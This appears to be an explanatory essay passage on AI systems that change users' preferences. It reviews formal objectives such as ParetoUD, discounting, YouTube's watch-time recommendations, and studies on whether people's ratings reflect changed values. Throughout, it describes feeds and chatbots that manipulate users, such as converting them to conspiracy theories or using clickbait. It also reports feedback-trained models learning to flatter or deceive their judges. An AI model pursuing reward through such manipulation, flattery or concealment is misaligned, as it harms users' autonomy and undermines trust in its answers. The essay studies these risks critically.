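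Adding up concurrent desires can also override a preference that all of a person's selves share. In another of the paper's examples, a woman rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the system influences her, and at 25 and 20 afterward. Both selves prefer inaction. Over ten steps, however, inaction totals 50, while influencing her at every step except the last totals 185. The later self has the same preferences but rates both options 20 points higher. Unless the two selves' ratings share a zero point, which was hard to establish for Aneri, the extra 135 may not measure anything that matters to the woman.

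### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which desires are used to score each step. The table shows how each way applies to Bob, Diana, the poet and a feed that can attract readers with clickbait, which reduces their trust.

| Objective | Desires that score each step | Influence it rewards | Where it may be too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at that step | converting Bob, if the horizon is above two | not in these examples |
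| Final reward | the person's at the end | converting Bob, at any horizon | not in these examples |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | keeping Bob a believer if he starts as one, pushing the poet | won't nudge a tired Diana |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had by then without the system | pushing the poet, clickbait | won't nudge Diana |
| Constrained real-time | the person's at that step, but the system must leave the course of those desires unchanged | none | won't nudge Diana |
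| Myopic reward | the person's now, for one step only | clickbait, keeping Bob a believer | won't nudge a tired Diana |
| Privileged reward | one set that the designer picks | whatever that set favors | whatever that set opposes |
| ParetoUD | every set the person could come to have | only influence that no set rates below inaction | won't nudge Diana |

The final-reward objective has a reasonable basis, since people often judge better in hindsight, but it is the most dangerous of the eight for Bob because it ignores his initial objection. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare a model's answers after reading them and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A model can then do well by flattering its judges or hiding information from them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*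 (2024) tested a version of this concern by training language models on user feedback, such as a thumbs up. The models could learn manipulative strategies for winning approval that standard evaluations might miss.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, has two parts. A policy qualifies only if every set of desires the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the system must then pick one that it can't improve for one set without making it worse for another. This guarantees that none of the person's possible selves has reason to wish the system didn't exist. However, any one of those selves can veto a policy by rating it below doing nothing. The original Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, but the tired Diana also vetoes the exercise, so the rule can block beneficial changes as well as harmful ones.

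### Shorter horizons and heavier discounting

If influencing people increases reward only after many steps, a designer might prevent it by making the system give less weight to future reward. Carroll and colleagues show that this works in some cases. A system that plans two steps ahead can't carry out a strategy that takes ten, and it may pass up a quicker one whose benefits come too late. With this two-step horizon, Bob keeps his original views.

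They also prove a partial converse for simple models with two sets of desires, no chance events and no way to reverse the change. If the best long-run average reward is higher after influencing the person than without influencing her, a system that adds up concurrent desires will influence her when its horizon is long enough. The extra reward keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds any initial loss.

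Discounting has a similar effect to a short horizon. If Bob's feed runs forever, leaving him alone is worth 10/(1 − γ), and converting him is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ). Converting him is worth more when γ is above 0.55. But discounting can also favour influence that does its damage later, because it gives later damage less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest news earns a feed 5 a step, while clickbait earns 10 once and leaves the reader so distrustful that every later step earns 3. Clickbait then has the higher discounted total when γ is below about 0.71.

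| γ | Leave Bob alone | Convert Bob | Honest news | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 800 | 50 | 37 |

No discount factor prevents both kinds of influence, and at γ = 0.6 the system engages in both. Discounting also doesn't help Bob once he believes. Doing nothing would reduce the system's reward by 100 at the next step and showing him more would increase it by 100, so the system keeps him a believer at every γ.

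Equal weighting therefore works against the original Bob, because his objection counts once and his later self's enthusiasm counts at every step. The problem is that his later years are scored by desires that the system produced, which is no reason to think those years matter less. A low γ doesn't fix this, because it makes all later scores smaller, including those of people whom nobody has manipulated.

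Engineers may also misjudge how far ahead a system effectively plans. Carroll and colleagues discuss YouTube, which around 2016 chose each recommendation by how long it would keep the user watching in that session. That watch time depends on the videos the system will recommend next. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining on session watch time can therefore bring the system close to a policy that plans far ahead, even though it looks shortsighted because it picks one video at a time.

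*Neural steering vectors* reports a month-long experiment with 1,996 people that varied how much a chatbot tried to build a relationship with its users. The results suggest how short horizons mislead designers in practice.

In the first conversation, people found the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 100, than the versions that avoided one. The advantage shrank as the month went on. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) concludes that developers will overestimate how much people approve of such behavior in the long run if they rely on short-term preferences, as they typically do in training.

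### When a changed answer is a changed desire

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows what the person wants at each date. Designers have to infer this from people's answers, which people may change because their values have changed or because they are tired. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people's answers to a moral question change.

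The researchers asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependents, the years of life to be gained and past violent crimes. People made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over at most two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of features and patients so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analyzed the 404 who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

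On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. The measure combines repeats within a session and repeats days apart, so some of this inconsistency occurred within a single day and can hardly be a change of values.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether their way of deciding had changed. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less often. The researchers then split the participants near the middle on both measures.

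| | Steady way of deciding | Changing way of deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Changing answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Programs trained to predict people's choices did worse with the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures than with the 147 who were steady on both. The error rate for the unsteady group was 16 percentage points higher on average when a program learned from one person's answers alone. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, though that model did worse than the single-person programs for all four groups. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since no program can fully predict answers given partly at random. But for three of the four sessions used for training, predictions for the 153 also got significantly worse as more choices went by, as we would expect if their way of deciding was drifting.

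The people with steady answers relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a designer should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Their participants were laypeople judging imaginary cases over a few days, so the study provides little evidence about how values change over years.

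Other evidence suggests that much of the variation in ratings of AI answers doesn't come from changes in people's values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which the same person scored identical content differently. It classified 14 as preferences people constructed while answering, and only one as a genuine attitude that hadn't yet settled. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" judgments.

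People's general wishes may be steadier. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By 2025, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5 to 32 percent, yet 92 percent agreed that their old description still fit. That figure probably overstates the stability, because agreeing with an old description is easier than writing a new one. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every changed rating as a new self with its own claims.

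### For and against later desires

Even when a change is genuine, a designer has to decide whether the system should follow it. The later self has to live with the result and may know things the earlier self didn't. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his desires while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps serving those desires, it will encourage habits he might have come to question. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences change what a person values in ways she can't fully foresee. A system that holds her to her present values may keep her from having such experiences.

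One technical way to favor later desires is to train more heavily on recent choices than on old ones. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) found that a method of this kind did much better than standard training when preferences had shifted sharply, and about as well when they hadn't. This kind of training discounts the past, on the assumption that the newest preference is the right target.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens if assistants do the opposite and pull people back toward their past values. A person's values follow her changing social surroundings, while her assistant draws her toward its own, slightly outdated record of what she values. If the values that suit her surroundings drift at a constant speed v, she ends up behind them by

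(α + λ)v/(λw)

where w is how strongly she learns from her surroundings, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly it updates its record. With no assistant, the lag is v/w. At the paper's default settings, where w is 0.05 and both α and λ are 0.1, she is 40 steps behind instead of 20. If the assistant updates its record five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps. In simulations, people with strongly anchoring assistants also took longer to recover from a sudden change in social conditions. They kept using the assistants anyway, because person and assistant were out of date together.

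This is a good argument against freezing people's values if, as the model assumes, some set of values suits society best at each moment and falling behind it makes people worse off. Tomašev and colleagues say they intend no ethical claim by this assumption, and accept that resisting social change is sometimes right. If a society is growing crueler, an assistant that slows its user's adaptation helps her, but in the model the delay is a loss.

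The main argument against deferring to later desires is that the system may have produced them. The believing Bob's approval is no better evidence than the approval of Pettigrew's adoptive father, whose government manipulated him into loving the child. A system that earns reward from satisfied users can earn more by making them easier to satisfy. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI were significantly more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice right after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. But a company that took such choices as its users' considered judgment would be treating an effect of its product as evidence of the product's value.

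People may also have desires about influence itself. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18 percent of respondents objected to AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent this wish directly, because its reward functions score steps, not the change from one reward function to another.

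### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to add what the model lacks. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and they regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable. Their system tries to improve the person's estimated well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five limits on how it may change her:

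- *Inner coherence*: conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her identity and her values must stay below a set level.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the factual errors behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
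- *Empowerment*: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

Bob and Diana are a useful test because their rewards are identical. Reflective endorsement lets the system convert Bob, because he is delighted by the end. Bounded influence can prevent the conversion. If the distance between Bob before and after his conversion is 1, and the baseline is to do nothing, then keeping him a believer for ten steps uses 10 units of influence, and a limit of 5 forbids it. But the same limit also forbids keeping Diana energized for ten steps, since that uses 10 units too.

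Epistemic integrity distinguishes converting Bob, which fills his head with falsehoods, from nudging Diana, which doesn't. This improves on the eight objectives, which depend only on how people rate what happens. But it doesn't cover changes that involve no factual mistake. Kanwal and Tran describe a feed that gradually shortens people's attention spans and draws them away from longer works. Someone who used to love novels and now prefers short videos needn't believe anything false, and she may be content with the change.

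For cases like hers, the proposal depends mostly on the budget and the baseline. The budget can miss influence because it compares only average preferences with and without the system. If a feed is equally likely to push a moderate to either political extreme, the average stays in the middle and the measured influence is zero. A designer could fix this by comparing the whole range of outcomes.

The baseline is harder to choose. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing the system with no intervention works badly where a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination, since she may need help to leave it. They suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead. They also say alignment remains "underdetermined without further normative commitments" about which changes are improvements. Their framework lets designers state those commitments but can't supply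 them. A designer who chooses a human tutor as the baseline, for example, has already decided that the ways tutors change their students' desires are acceptable.
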